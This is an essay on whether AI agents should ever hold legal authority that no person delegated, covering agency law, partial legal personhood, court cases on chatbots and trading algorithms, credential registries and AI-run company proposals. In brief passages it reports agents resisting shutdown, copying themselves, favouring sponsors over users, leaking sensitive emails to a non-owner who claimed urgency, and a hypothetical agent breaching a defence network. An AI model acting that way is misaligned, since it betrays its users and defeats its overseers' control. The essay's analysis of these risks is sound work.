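# Should AI agents ever hold authority that no human delegated to them?

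## What it means to hold authority, and where delegation ends

An AI agent is software that plans and acts towards a goal without a person approving each step. Companies and individuals now let such agents open accounts, buy and sell, move money and run small businesses. An agent usually acts on behalf of a person or organisation, whom lawyers call the principal. The agent then has derivative authority, which means that the principal lends it certain powers, sets limits on them and can take them back.

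An AI agent with undelegated authority would own money, make contracts or bring lawsuits in its own right, with no principal who had granted those powers or could withdraw them. Human adults hold this kind of authority, and companies hold something close to it, though their shareholders can usually dissolve them. AI systems do not hold it at present. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that wherever the law has settled the matter, it classes AI systems as objects, which can neither hold rights nor owe duties. When an object does damage, courts look for a person to hold responsible, such as its owner, maker or user.

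Suppose an AI agent controls an account with a cloud provider. It buys storage, resells it, collects the payments in a digital wallet and uses them to pay the provider's bills. While cutting costs, it deletes the wrong files, and its customers permanently lose their data. Who authorised the agent to sell storage? Who owns the money in the wallet? Whom can the customers sue? Who can stop the agent before it does the same thing again? These questions are all easy to answer if a company set the agent up last week and its staff still work there, but none is easy if there is no company behind the agent. Any proposal for the legal status of AI agents has to answer all four.

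### Power, authority and personality

The storage agent has the password to the account and the key to the wallet. This technical access gives it practical power, but doesn't settle whether its sales bind anybody. A thief who steals the password has the same practical power as the account's owner, and an owner who forgets it loses that power but still owns the account.

Legal authority is the power to act so that the law gives effect to the act. In *Legal Power*, Lindahl and Reidhav (2017) distinguish it from practical ability and from permission. On their definition, a person exercises legal power when showing an intention to bring about a legal result is essential to that result. Signing a lease meets this definition, but knocking over a vase in a shop does not, because any debt to the shopkeeper arises whatever the customer intended. Legal power also differs from permission, since people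 can have the power to do what they have promised not to do. A landowner who has promised a neighbour never to sell to a developer can still transfer the land to one, though the neighbour will then have a claim for breach of contract.

Engineers use the word "authorisation" for access to a system, which makes practical power easy to mistake for legal authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) observes that the technical protocols through which agents connect to tools and to one another can establish that an agent exists and that a system let it in, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted it the authority it used. The paper is arguing for its own registration scheme, but this observation holds without it.

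Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties oneself. It can exist without authority. A baby, for example, can own an inheritance but cannot sell it. A person can also exercise authority without having much of a stake in the result. An employee who signs a supply contract for an employer binds the employer but acquires no right to the goods. Such an employee is a legal agent, someone authorised to act for another party and bind that party. It is unsettled whether software could fill a similar role without being a person. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki, 2019) compares the possibilities. If the law treats an AI as a tool, a contract that it drafts badly most likely still binds its owner. If the law treats it as a representative, the contract may fail because the AI exceeded its authority. The AI does not become a party to the contract in either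 case.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) notes that the vast majority of legal systems have two kinds of legal person. Natural persons are human beings, and juristic persons are all the others, such as companies and states. According to Alexander and colleagues, the law recognises natural persons, who exist regardless of it, but creates juristic ones. The law can also take away what it creates, so a court can dissolve a company but can't do anything comparable to a human being.

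"Giving rights to AI" can mean two things. A legislature might create a juristic person connected with an AI system because doing so is convenient, and give it whatever rights serve that purpose. Or it might recognise that an AI system is the kind of being that already deserves rights. Alexander and colleagues tentatively favour recognition for some hypothetical, very human-like future systems because it would keep the law coherent, but they think today's systems should remain objects. Arguments about whether an agent may hold a wallet or sign a contract mostly concern the first approach, where the test is whether granting the rights is useful.

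### Personality comes in parts

On the traditional definition, a legal person is anything that holds rights or duties, or has the capacity to hold them, which makes legal personhood all or nothing. In *Legal Personhood* (2023), Kurki argues that it is a bundle that someone can hold in part. The all-or-nothing view poorly describes slaves in the American South before the Civil War, who could not make enforceable contracts but could be prosecuted by the state and could appeal their convictions.

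Some parts of the bundle require nothing of the holder, and a newborn baby has all of them. They include protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property, freedom from being owned, and standing in court through a representative. The other parts, which are making contracts without a representative and answering for crimes and civil wrongs, require a holder who can act. A sane adult has both sets. Kurki holds that an entity can have some parts without others, and that it can be a legal person for limited purposes only.

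For the storage agent, the parts of legal personhood that matter are owning the money in the wallet, contracting with customers in its own name, suing a customer who does not pay, being sued by a customer whose data it destroyed, and being punished. A legislature could grant some of these and withhold others. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) recommend this approach in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They would ask which rights and responsibilities it is useful to attach to which system, rather than what an AI really is. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a status made up mostly of duties, under which courts could fine the agent, order it to stop and require it to carry insurance, but the agent would get no human-like rights. It also warns that full personhood could shield people who want an agent to take the blame for harm they set in motion.

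Some of these parts are useless without others. An agent that cannot own money cannot pay a fine, and Kurki makes the same point about compensation for civil wrongs in a 2019 chapter. If the agent had duties but no property, a court would have to use other sanctions, such as disabling the software.

A remedy may also require less legal personality than it seems to. Leibo and colleagues draw on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hiding behind shell companies. They suggest that courts could treat an ownerless agent, one that keeps running with no identifiable owner or principal, as a person in the same way and seize its operating funds. Alexander and colleagues instead read the precedent as giving the court control over property whose owner is absent or unknown, without implying that the property has duties. The property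 may be a ship or, as in an 1828 American case, 422 casks of wine. This seems the better account of existing law. If it is right, a court could in principle seize the storage agent's wallet without making the agent a person.

A deeper disagreement is whether a juristic person can do without people. Alexander and colleagues hold that it must ultimately be associated with natural persons, who lend it their will. On their view, a river with legal personality is really an organisation of humans with duties towards the river. Kurki is more permissive. He imagines a property tycoon who founds a company to promote business in one district, puts an AI in irrevocable control and walks away. If a customer then owes the company $5,000, the company has a claim to the money but the tycoon does not. Kurki concludes that the AI in charge would count as a legal person, acting as administrator of a project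 that a human defined. He is uneasy about the case where the AI drifts away from that project and serves nobody's purpose. He thinks that as long as the law recognised the contracts, it would still have to treat the AI as a person, and that it would probably be making a moral mistake.

### When authority is undelegated

How much freedom an agent has does not show whether its authority is derivative. Kurki's chapter separates two scales. One measures how far the AI's assets and debts are separate from its owner's, and the other measures whether it acts without supervision. A trading program at an investment bank scores zero on both, since every trade it makes is the bank's trade. If the bank puts the program in charge of a subsidiary and promises not to interfere in individual trades, the program has wide freedom, and the subsidiary's creditors cannot collect from the bank. But the bank can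 still close the subsidiary at any time. Kurki likens this to the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund with which a slave could trade and run up debts, and which the master could take back at will. Such authority is derivative, however broad it is. It becomes undelegated when nobody who granted it can withdraw it, as with the tycoon's company.

Authority is not delegated merely because it originates in law made by people. If a statute allowed AI agents to own property, their power to own it would come from human legislation, but so does a company's power to sue and, in many countries, an adult's power to make a will. If an origin in human law counted as delegation, the answer to whether AI agents should ever hold undelegated authority would be "never" by definition.

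Delegated and undelegated authority can usefully be distinguished by whether there is a principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) quotes the standard American definition of an agency relationship, in which one person agrees that another shall act on the first person's behalf and subject to that person's control, and the other consents. A legislature that passes a companies act does not enter such a relationship with each company, since it does not tell the company what to sell or answer for its debts. The question is therefore about undelegated authority in the narrower sense of powers that no particular principal granted or can revoke.

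Powers of that sort can still be controlled. A legislature can repeal a statute, and a court can dissolve a juristic person or look past it to the people involved. But these are legal powers, and the legislature or court may lack the practical power to enforce its decision. An order to freeze the storage agent's wallet achieves little if only the agent holds the key.

### How delegation fails

In some cases there never was a principal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this absence "by design", meaning that someone sets an agent up to act on its own behalf. Agents can also create other agents. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's question of who owns an agent that another agent created without human instruction. Cowen answered that nobody does. Fagan thinks ordinary property law can do better, and would give the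 new agent to the owner of the old one wherever the link is traceable. The question is becoming less hypothetical. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 report by the AI developer Anthropic that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. A person will normally have launched the first agent in the line, and a court may hold that person liable for doing so. But building and releasing an agent does not make someone its principal if the agent never acted on that person's behalf.

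In other cases the principal has gone or cannot be found. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper, considers agents whose owner dies or loses the cryptographic keys, and agents that belong to a DAO (a group or fund governed by blockchain software and token votes) whose members have lost interest. The blockchain does not register the change, and the agent goes on working and paying its bills. Fagan describes an automated newsletter that gathers articles, bills subscribers and covers its own costs after the record of who owns it has disappeared. All these cases are hypothetical. Fagan adds that an owner might deliberately become untraceable to take the profits untaxed. That owner would still be a principal and the agent's authority would still be derivative, but a customer could not tell the agent from one with no owner. Any rule that treats apparently ownerless agents more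 leniently than owned ones would therefore attract people with a reason to hide.

The most ordinary failure is an agent going beyond what its principal allowed. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Instructions never cover everything, and agency law has rules for deciding what a principal implicitly permitted, but layers of software make those rules harder to apply. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), a single general instruction to a commercial developer tool can now launch whole teams of sub-agents, which obscures the chain of causes between the user and the result. Someone can still be held responsible, however. Blycha and colleagues argue that the deployer, the party that puts an agent to work, cannot claim to be surprised by overreach, because published incidents have made it a foreseeable risk.

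None of these failures gives an agent authority of its own. The agent keeps its practical power but is not acting on any person's authority. If the storage agent merely ignored its company's instructions, the customers can sue the company and the company can close the account. If the agent's owner has died, the money belongs to the estate, though the executor may not find the key. If the agent never acted for anyone, the law has no settled answer. Fagan would award such software to the first party that gains access to it and takes custody, which would give it an owner without making it a legal person.

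There are four competing positions on what the law should do. Under the first, every power an AI agent uses must trace back to a responsible person, so the storage agent should not have been trading without one. The second would let an AI run the storage business through a company, as long as people own the company. The third would let the agent hold the wallet and pay customers from it, with no human owner. The fourth would have legislatures forbid AI personhood in advance, so that no court could treat the agent as the owner of the money or as the defendant.

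## The view that every power must trace back to a responsible person

Of the four positions, this one is the closest to existing law. Its supporters would let an AI agent do nearly anything a person may lawfully delegate, as long as the agent's authority comes from a principal who answers for what it does. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes a minimum version that OpenAI proposed in 2023, under which "at least one human entity is accountable for every uncompensated direct harm" that an agent causes.

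On this view, a company that must compensate customers for lost files has a reason to test its storage agent, restrict which files it can delete and keep someone on call who can shut it down. The agent has no comparable reason, since it has no money or career to lose. If the company could blame the agent instead, it would have less reason to take care, and customers would have a claim against software that could not pay them. Tracing power to a responsible person also gives courts someone to enforce orders against. If a judge orders the company to close the agent's account, the company can comply because it has the password. This approach doesn't require a new kind of legal person, because courts have long experience deciding when one party's acts count as another's.

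### How agency law assigns responsibility

The main American reference on that question is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts and legislatures widely treat it as authoritative, though it is not legislation. Its rules are easiest to follow when the agent is human, so suppose the owner of the storage business hires a manager to sell storage.

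The relationship begins with consent and control, so the owner must appoint the manager and the manager must accept. The manager then owes the owner loyalty, care, obedience and honest reporting.

The manager has "actual authority" to follow the owner's instructions and to do whatever else the manager reasonably understands to be needed to carry them out. Riedl and Desai describe an agent told to send a document by overnight mail for no more than $100. The agent may choose the carrier, because the instructions don't name one, but an agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50.

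The doctrine of apparent authority protects customers, who cannot see these private instructions. If the owner introduces the manager as the person who sets prices but privately forbids discounts above 10%, a customer whom the manager promises 20% can hold the owner to the deal. The customer's belief that the manager has authority must be reasonable, and it must trace back to something the owner said or did, because the manager's own claims are not enough.

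Sometimes the manager has neither kind of authority, for instance to sell the owner's building. The sale then does not bind the owner, and the buyer can claim against the manager for implying a power that did not exist. The owner may still ratify the sale by adopting it afterwards, and the law then treats it as authorised from the start. An owner who knows the important facts and keeps the money has probably ratified the sale.

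Accidents and other wrongs follow separate rules. Under the Restatement provisions that Kolt sets out, a principal is liable for wrongful conduct that it authorised or ratified, and for harm caused by its own negligence in choosing, training or supervising the agent. An employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs, even if the employer was careful. The owner can end the manager's authority at any time, although firing the manager may breach the employment contract.

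Two parts of this arrangement work only if the manager is a person. The manager must consent to the relationship at the start and be worth suing when a deal goes beyond what the owner allowed.

### Why software counts as an instrument

Under the Restatement, an agent must be a person, meaning a human being, an organisation or some other entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. A computer program is therefore not a legal agent, however capable it is. A comment in the Restatement classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", the same category as a telephone. The comment is limited to the position "at present", and a legislature could give software the capacity to hold rights and owe obligations. Kolt points out that the comment cites a single article in support and none of the earlier scholarship that argued the other way.

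Some of those scholars would apply agency rules to software once it is autonomous enough. Whether software counts as an agent or an instrument matters most when it does something its user never wanted. If the storage agent were a legal agent and sold ten years of storage for a dollar, the company could argue that the agent had exceeded its authority, leaving the customer with a claim against software that owns nothing. Kolt quotes a warning from the scholar Matthew Oliver that the rules on wrongs could also reward neglect. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal had, so operators might reduce their liability by controlling their software less. Treating the software as an instrument holds the company more firmly responsible, because the software's acts are then the company's own and the company can't avoid liability in either of these ways.

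Contract statutes take the same approach. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract between their users even if no human knew of the deal or read its terms. A program and a human can form one too. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. Section 14 establishes only that a contract can exist, while ordinary law and the act's other provisions determine whose contract it is and what it requires.

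In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting. It lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding whose act a system's output is. Otherwise, it attributes the output to the person who uses the system to produce it. One party cannot rely on an automated act that the other could not reasonably have expected if the first party knew, or should have known, that the act was unexpected. Under this rule, a customer could probably keep an ill-advised 30% discount but not ten years of storage bought for a dollar. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, but this one shows that legislators can protect users from absurd results without giving the software legal status.

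### Attribution in court

In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt had booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death, and a chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that a passenger could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's staff later refused the reduced fare because the airline did not allow retroactive applications, and Moffatt claimed the difference of $880 (Law360 Canada, *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability regarding misinformation*, 2024).

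In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a "remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it (quoted in Sookman, 2024). It found that Air Canada had negligently given Moffatt false information, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

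Commentators cite *Moffatt* far more often than its legal weight justifies. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The phrase "separate legal entity" was how the tribunal read the airline's case, and not necessarily what the airline meant to argue. According to Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, neither side appears to have offered evidence about what the chatbot was or who had built it. The decision is good evidence of how a court will react when a company denies responsibility for its own website, but nobody in the case seriously defended the view that a power need not trace back to a responsible person.

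*Quoine v B2C2* was much more contested. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it through an algorithm. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's software cut off its supply of market prices. B2C2's program switched to a fallback price, set for when the order book was nearly empty, and sold ether for about ten bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate. The buyers were other customers' accounts, which Quoine's software was automatically closing out. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

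In the Singapore Court of Appeal case *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine's main defence was that the contracts were void or voidable for unilateral mistake. This doctrine can release a mistaken party if the other side knew of the mistake. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked to the programmer's knowledge. As WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains, the majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and had set out to profit from that. The relevant period ran from the writing of the program until the contract was formed. B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen, did not have that knowledge. The majority also thought that the buyers were mistaken about how the platform worked, not about the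 terms of the contracts.

Four of the five judges upheld Quoine's liability for breach of contract and left damages for a separate hearing. The fifth, Lord Mance, dissented. He would have allowed the reversal, based on what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. The majority's ruling is a final appellate decision, but its reasoning depends on the algorithms being deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same outputs. A court can trace such a program's trades back to a choice that somebody made. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses non-deterministic systems that run without human involvement. An agent built on a language model may set a price that no programmer chose or foresaw, which makes the programmer's knowledge a much weaker basis for deciding a case. Lord Mance's test would work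 better for such agents because it does not depend on how the program reached its price.

*Mobley v. Workday* extends attribution from the company that uses the software to the one that supplies it. Derek Mobley said he had applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers' Workday systems and been rejected every time. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only sold software and did not make hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent to proceed, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates. She dismissed a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.

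The legal agent in that ruling is Workday, a company with assets and lawyers, not its software. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. In both orders, the judge decided which claims could go forward, not whether the tools had discriminated.

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. They may still use other defences, including evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another party shares the fault. A customer suing the storage business would still have to prove the ordinary elements of a claim, but the company could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

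### Attribution in place of personhood

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) generalise from decisions of this kind. They think that writers on AI personhood have treated three questions as one: what legal status an AI has, to whom the law should attribute its conduct, and how society should govern it. A court can attribute an AI's conduct to someone without deciding the AI's legal status. Agency law, employers' liability, the rules on electronic contracts and the rules that attribute employees' acts to companies already connect an AI's conduct to people. Gervais and Nay conclude that attribution achieves the practical aims of proposals for AI personhood without suggesting that the AI has moral standing.

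Intention also poses a problem, because many legal rules depend on what somebody meant. Fraud, for example, usually requires a person who knew that a statement was false. If a company's AI agent lies to a customer and no employee knew about it, it may seem that nobody committed fraud. Gervais and Nay reply that courts already infer intent from conduct and impute it to companies, which have no minds, so legal intent has never simply described someone's state of mind. Courts could likewise decide that an AI's conduct counts as intentional under a particular rule, and attribute it to the principal.

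The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take a different approach to the same gap. Their 2024 essay describes AI systems as risky agents without intentions. As Kolt summarises them, courts can ascribe intentions to such systems or apply objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would have done. Under an objective standard, a court can ask whether a reasonable company would have let the storage agent delete files without a backup, whatever the agent meant by deleting them. Ayres and Balkin's guiding principle is that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. This works better than trying to establish the machine's state of mind, because the evidence then concerns choices that people made and can change. It works less well for offences meant to punish deliberate wrongdoing, such as fraud, which carelessness alone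 does not prove.

Long chains of software make it difficult to trace an action to a responsible person. *Operational Agency* imagines a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the software, the user only asked for a report, and the developer can argue that it sold a general-purpose tool. The paper proposes that courts examine how the system behaved, including the goals it pursued, the outcomes it could predict and the safeguards it had. Courts would then use the findings as evidence of how careful each human party was. They could do this without treating the AI as a legal person, but they would need records good enough to reconstruct what happened.

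### What the responsible person can control

Kolt accepts that people should answer for AI agents but doubts that people can control agents with the methods that work on employees. An employer can offer a bonus or threaten dismissal, and both depend on the employee wanting something. An AI agent does not care about money by default. Developers could build agents that did, but Kolt notes that this would recreate the conflict of interest that agency law exists to suppress, since an agent that wants money for itself has a reason to take it from its principal. This is a reason not to let an agent have its own funds, but only if the agent comes to value them. Kolt also thinks many failures come from incompetence, and a bonus does not help an agent that has misunderstood the task.

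A human who checked every step would remove most of the benefit of using agents, because companies use them to work faster and on a larger scale than people can. Other AI systems can do the checking, but they can fail in the same ways, and people may become less careful because a monitor is there. Enforcement is also difficult, since the fines and prison sentences a state can impose on human agents do not deter software by default. A principal can dismiss a human agent, but switching off an AI agent may be costly if a business depends on it, and Kolt cites research on the possibility that a capable agent would resist.

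These doubts weaken one part of the case for derivative authority, the claim that the responsible person will keep control. The owner of the storage business may have the legal right to stop the agent but learn about the deleted files a day too late. The doubts strengthen the other part, the claim that somebody should be held liable, because a penalty that does not deter the agent may still deter the company.

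Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more optimistic because they think engineers can solve problems that incentives cannot. They use agency law as a list of harms and look for technical ways to prevent them. An agent usually reaches an outside service through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that the service accepts. If the cloud provider's API has no command for permanent deletion, the agent cannot permanently delete anything through it, whatever the agent intends. Such a limit can restrain software more reliably than the threat of a lawsuit restrains a human, but it protects only against dangers the API's designers foresaw.

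### Whose agent is it?

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, shows that treating the user as the obvious principal, as this section has so far, is too simple. Lee uses the term "shadow principals" for the companies that design, build and market an agent, because they continue to influence what it does while it supposedly acts for the user. Their influence is persistent and extensive, but incomplete and mostly hidden, and Lee argues that current agency law has no adequate way to deal with these companies.

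In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for less than $500. The user's AI agent finds it at $450 and at $425, but buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) divides control of an agent among four parties. One company trains the model, another may run it on its servers, a third adds instructions and tools, and the user types a request. The user can't see or change most of what the other three have done. Outsiders can also interfere by planting instructions in a document that the agent will read. The paper reports a study of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents when their hidden instructions favoured the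 sponsored ones. In another study, agents with nothing to gain disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone who was not their owner said the request was urgent.

Cheong and colleagues conclude that AI agents are not ready to be legal agents, because they cannot give one party undivided loyalty and the threat of liability cannot discipline them. An earlier draft, *Agents Aren't Agents*, discusses a hypothetical literary agency that uses AI to pitch manuscripts to publishers. It concludes that the only plausible arrangement is for the agency itself to be the author's legal agent and take full responsibility for the software. Limits on employers' liability would not help the agency much. Courts sometimes excuse an employer when an employee was pursuing personal business, but software normally has none, so every malfunction would count as part of the job. However, the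 agency could reduce its duties through terms of service that few users read, and might discard records that would show who was at fault.

This is a serious objection to the idea of a faithful software servant but a weaker one to derivative authority, because every party in the chain is a person or a company. The storage customers may have four parties to sue, each with a reason to blame the other three, and no access to the logs. Kolt suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. This would often shift liability from the user toward the developer, who can test and alter the system. The view can fit the way companies build these products only if it allows several responsible parties behind each agent instead of one principal. It then has to settle each party's share of responsibility, and adding the agent as another defendant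 would not make that easier.

### Credentials and registries

Engineers' counterpart to derivative authority is a credential that is signed, limited and short-lived. The owner of the storage business would have an authorisation server issue the agent a token instead of giving it the master password. The token is a small file that might allow purchases of up to $200 a day from one cloud provider until Friday. Its cryptographic signature lets the provider verify that it is genuine and unaltered. If the agent tries to spend $300 in a day, or to buy anything on Saturday, the provider refuses. The agent can pass a sub-agent a narrower token, which might let it read price lists but not buy anything. If the owner revokes the token, a provider that checks for revocation will stop accepting it, but one that does not will accept it until it expires.

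Requiring a token before an agent acts improves on ordinary agency law, where a court decides whether an act was authorised after the damage is done. An agent whose owner has disappeared will also lose its permissions unless somebody renews them. But a token gives access, not legal authority, since the person who clicked "approve" may have had no right to commit the company. It also cannot express an instruction such as "do not buy anything foolish".

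In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues published the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a registration scheme that tries to join the technical record to the legal one. It would register each AI agent as a legal object and tie it to one or more identified legal persons. Machine-readable legal documents, cryptographically attached to the agent, would set out what it may do and which laws apply, and software would check each act against them as it happened. The design also includes a way to revoke the agent's authority, which Blycha and colleagues call a legal kill switch.

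The scheme has no place for an agent that acts on its own behalf, because the registry would have no legal person to tie it to. Similarly, an agent cut off from its principal may keep running, but it has lost the link its authority depended on. AULA is therefore among the purest written proposals for derivative authority. It is untested, and its designers list empirical validation and the law needed to support it among the open questions.

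Registration works only if other parties check for it. Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents, and they discuss making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. Until then, an unregistered agent can trade with anyone who does not ask for credentials. Blycha and colleagues also believe, though they cite no survey, that most organisations already contain AI agents that nobody approved. Many of these agents can still be traced to a responsible party, because the company that runs one by accident is usually identifiable and has money.

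This view cannot deal with an agent that has no traceable principal, holds the key to its own wallet and rents computers from a provider that does not check who its customers are. Such an agent does not need a token from anyone. A court can declare that it has no authority, but that does not identify anyone to pay for the harm. The declaration may even make things worse for people who dealt with the agent honestly. If the storage agent never had authority to contract and nobody is responsible for it, customers who paid for a year of storage may have had no contract with anyone.

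## The view that AI agents may run companies that people own

The storage customers would be in a stronger position if the agent had traded through a company. A company can own the wallet, make the contracts and be sued when files disappear. Supporters of the second position would let an AI run such a company without a person approving its decisions, as long as people own it. The owners would normally have limited liability, meaning they would not have to pay the company's debts from their own money. A person would still be responsible for the agent, but might not have to pay for everything it did.

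AI agents already manage businesses without any special kind of company. In April 2026 a shop called Andon Market opened in San Francisco as an experiment in how much of a retail business an AI can manage. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes how the AI in charge, called Luna, decides what to stock, what to charge and how to run the shop from day to day. Luna also hires the employees and posts monthly updates on the shop's blog. These tasks make up most of a human shop manager's job. Legally, though, Luna owns none of the goods and employs nobody, and its orders and job offers count as acts of whoever operates the shop.

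Two detailed proposals describe a type of company designed for an AI like Luna. Three scholars have proposed the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp. A draft bill in Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC.

### Which AI did it?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, sends cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers and takes advice from an online mapping service. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the AI whose name appears in the logs. Before a court can decide who is liable,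 somebody has to work out how many AIs there were and which one did it.

Arbel and colleagues split this problem into two. "Thin" identity ties an AI's act to the human behind it, much as banking rules tie a payment to a known customer. "Thick" identity distinguishes AI actors from one another by sorting models, copies and sub-agents into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals.

The first position needs only thin identity. Arbel and colleagues want both kinds, because they think that holding people liable won't prevent enough harm. They imagine a legal system that can punish only Walmart when a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage. The company may have had no way of knowing what the employee would do, while the employee could have chosen not to kill. An AI agent's owner may be just as unable to foresee what the agent will do, so Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able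 to take something away from the agent itself.

A penalty of that kind has to reach the right target. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna is blamed for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not restrain Betty. If instead both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings before the court can take them. The law would need to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Copies of an AI model pose the same difficulty, since they may share a goal or compete, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

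### How an A-corp would work

The A-corp is meant to get around this difficulty by giving AIs a reason to sort themselves into coherent groups. It is a legal person that people own and AIs run, and it can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An act legally counts as the company's only if it carries a digital certificate unique to the company. The human owner gives an AI manager control of the certificate through a secret cryptographic key, and the manager can issue more limited tokens to other AIs.

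These would work like the tokens that engineers already use. If the storage business were an A-corp, the cloud provider would check a sub-agent's token before accepting its order, but would not need to know whether it was the same sub-agent that ordered yesterday.

The legal effect would be stricter than that of an ordinary token. Arbel and colleagues would treat anything an AI does under the company's credentials as the company's own act. The company could not argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its powers, because the sub-agent would not legally exist. If a manager carelessly let a sub-agent sign any contract, the company would be bound by the contracts the sub-agent signed.

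Thick identity is supposed to grow out of this rule. Whatever an AI is trying to achieve, it needs money and computing power, and the A-corp holds both. A manager therefore has reason to give broad powers only to AIs whose goals it trusts, and narrow, temporary powers to the rest. Some managers will misjudge this, and their companies will lose money, fail to pay for computing power and stop operating. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with coherent goals, without any official having to inspect the goals of the models inside.

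Nobody has run an A-corp, so this prediction rests on an analogy with ordinary firms. It also assumes that AIs will respond to losing money, which matters for deciding who should pay for harm. Another weakness, suggested by the twins, is that copies of one model that shared a goal could run two A-corps, taking the risks through one and keeping the savings in the other. Arbel and colleagues answer that registering and funding each company costs money, and that splitting a business up makes it harder to run. This is a good reason not to expect a company for every copy, but two would be cheap enough. Selection also depends on some companies failing, and a failed company may leave its victims unpaid.

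An A-corp would have to have human owners and disclose who they are, whereas many American states let people form a limited liability company (LLC) without disclosing who owns it. A sale of the company would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. A registry would store the keys that let other parties check the company's signatures. It could also list what each of the company's agents may do, such as making commitments of up to $10,000 until a certain date. A supplier's software could check an order against the list in milliseconds.

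Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to register voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle had no chance to ask for its credentials, and a money launderer would rather deal with someone who doesn't ask for them. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to use an A-corp when they take significant actions in public, and require businesses to check that they do.

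The certificate works better for contracts than for accidents. A supplier can refuse an unsigned order, but an agent could break into the defence contractor's network through a router with a factory-set password. If the agent presented no credentials, there would be no signature to trace, and on a strict reading of the rule, the A-corp would have done nothing. The scheme therefore also needs a rule that holds the company responsible for what its AIs do without signing. Investigators would still have to find out whose AIs they were, which was the original question.

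### Delaware's draft bill

The 2 June draft of the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is narrower and far more specific than the A-corp proposal. It would create AICs and confine them to a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which chosen businesses can obtain exemptions from some state rules.

Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called the member, who designates an AI agent as manager to run the business. The draft makes the manager a legal agent of the company, even though software cannot be one under the Restatement. The draft also drops the usual requirement of consent, since the operating agreement binds the AI whether or not it signs. The AI would own no property, so a customer with a claim would sue the company.

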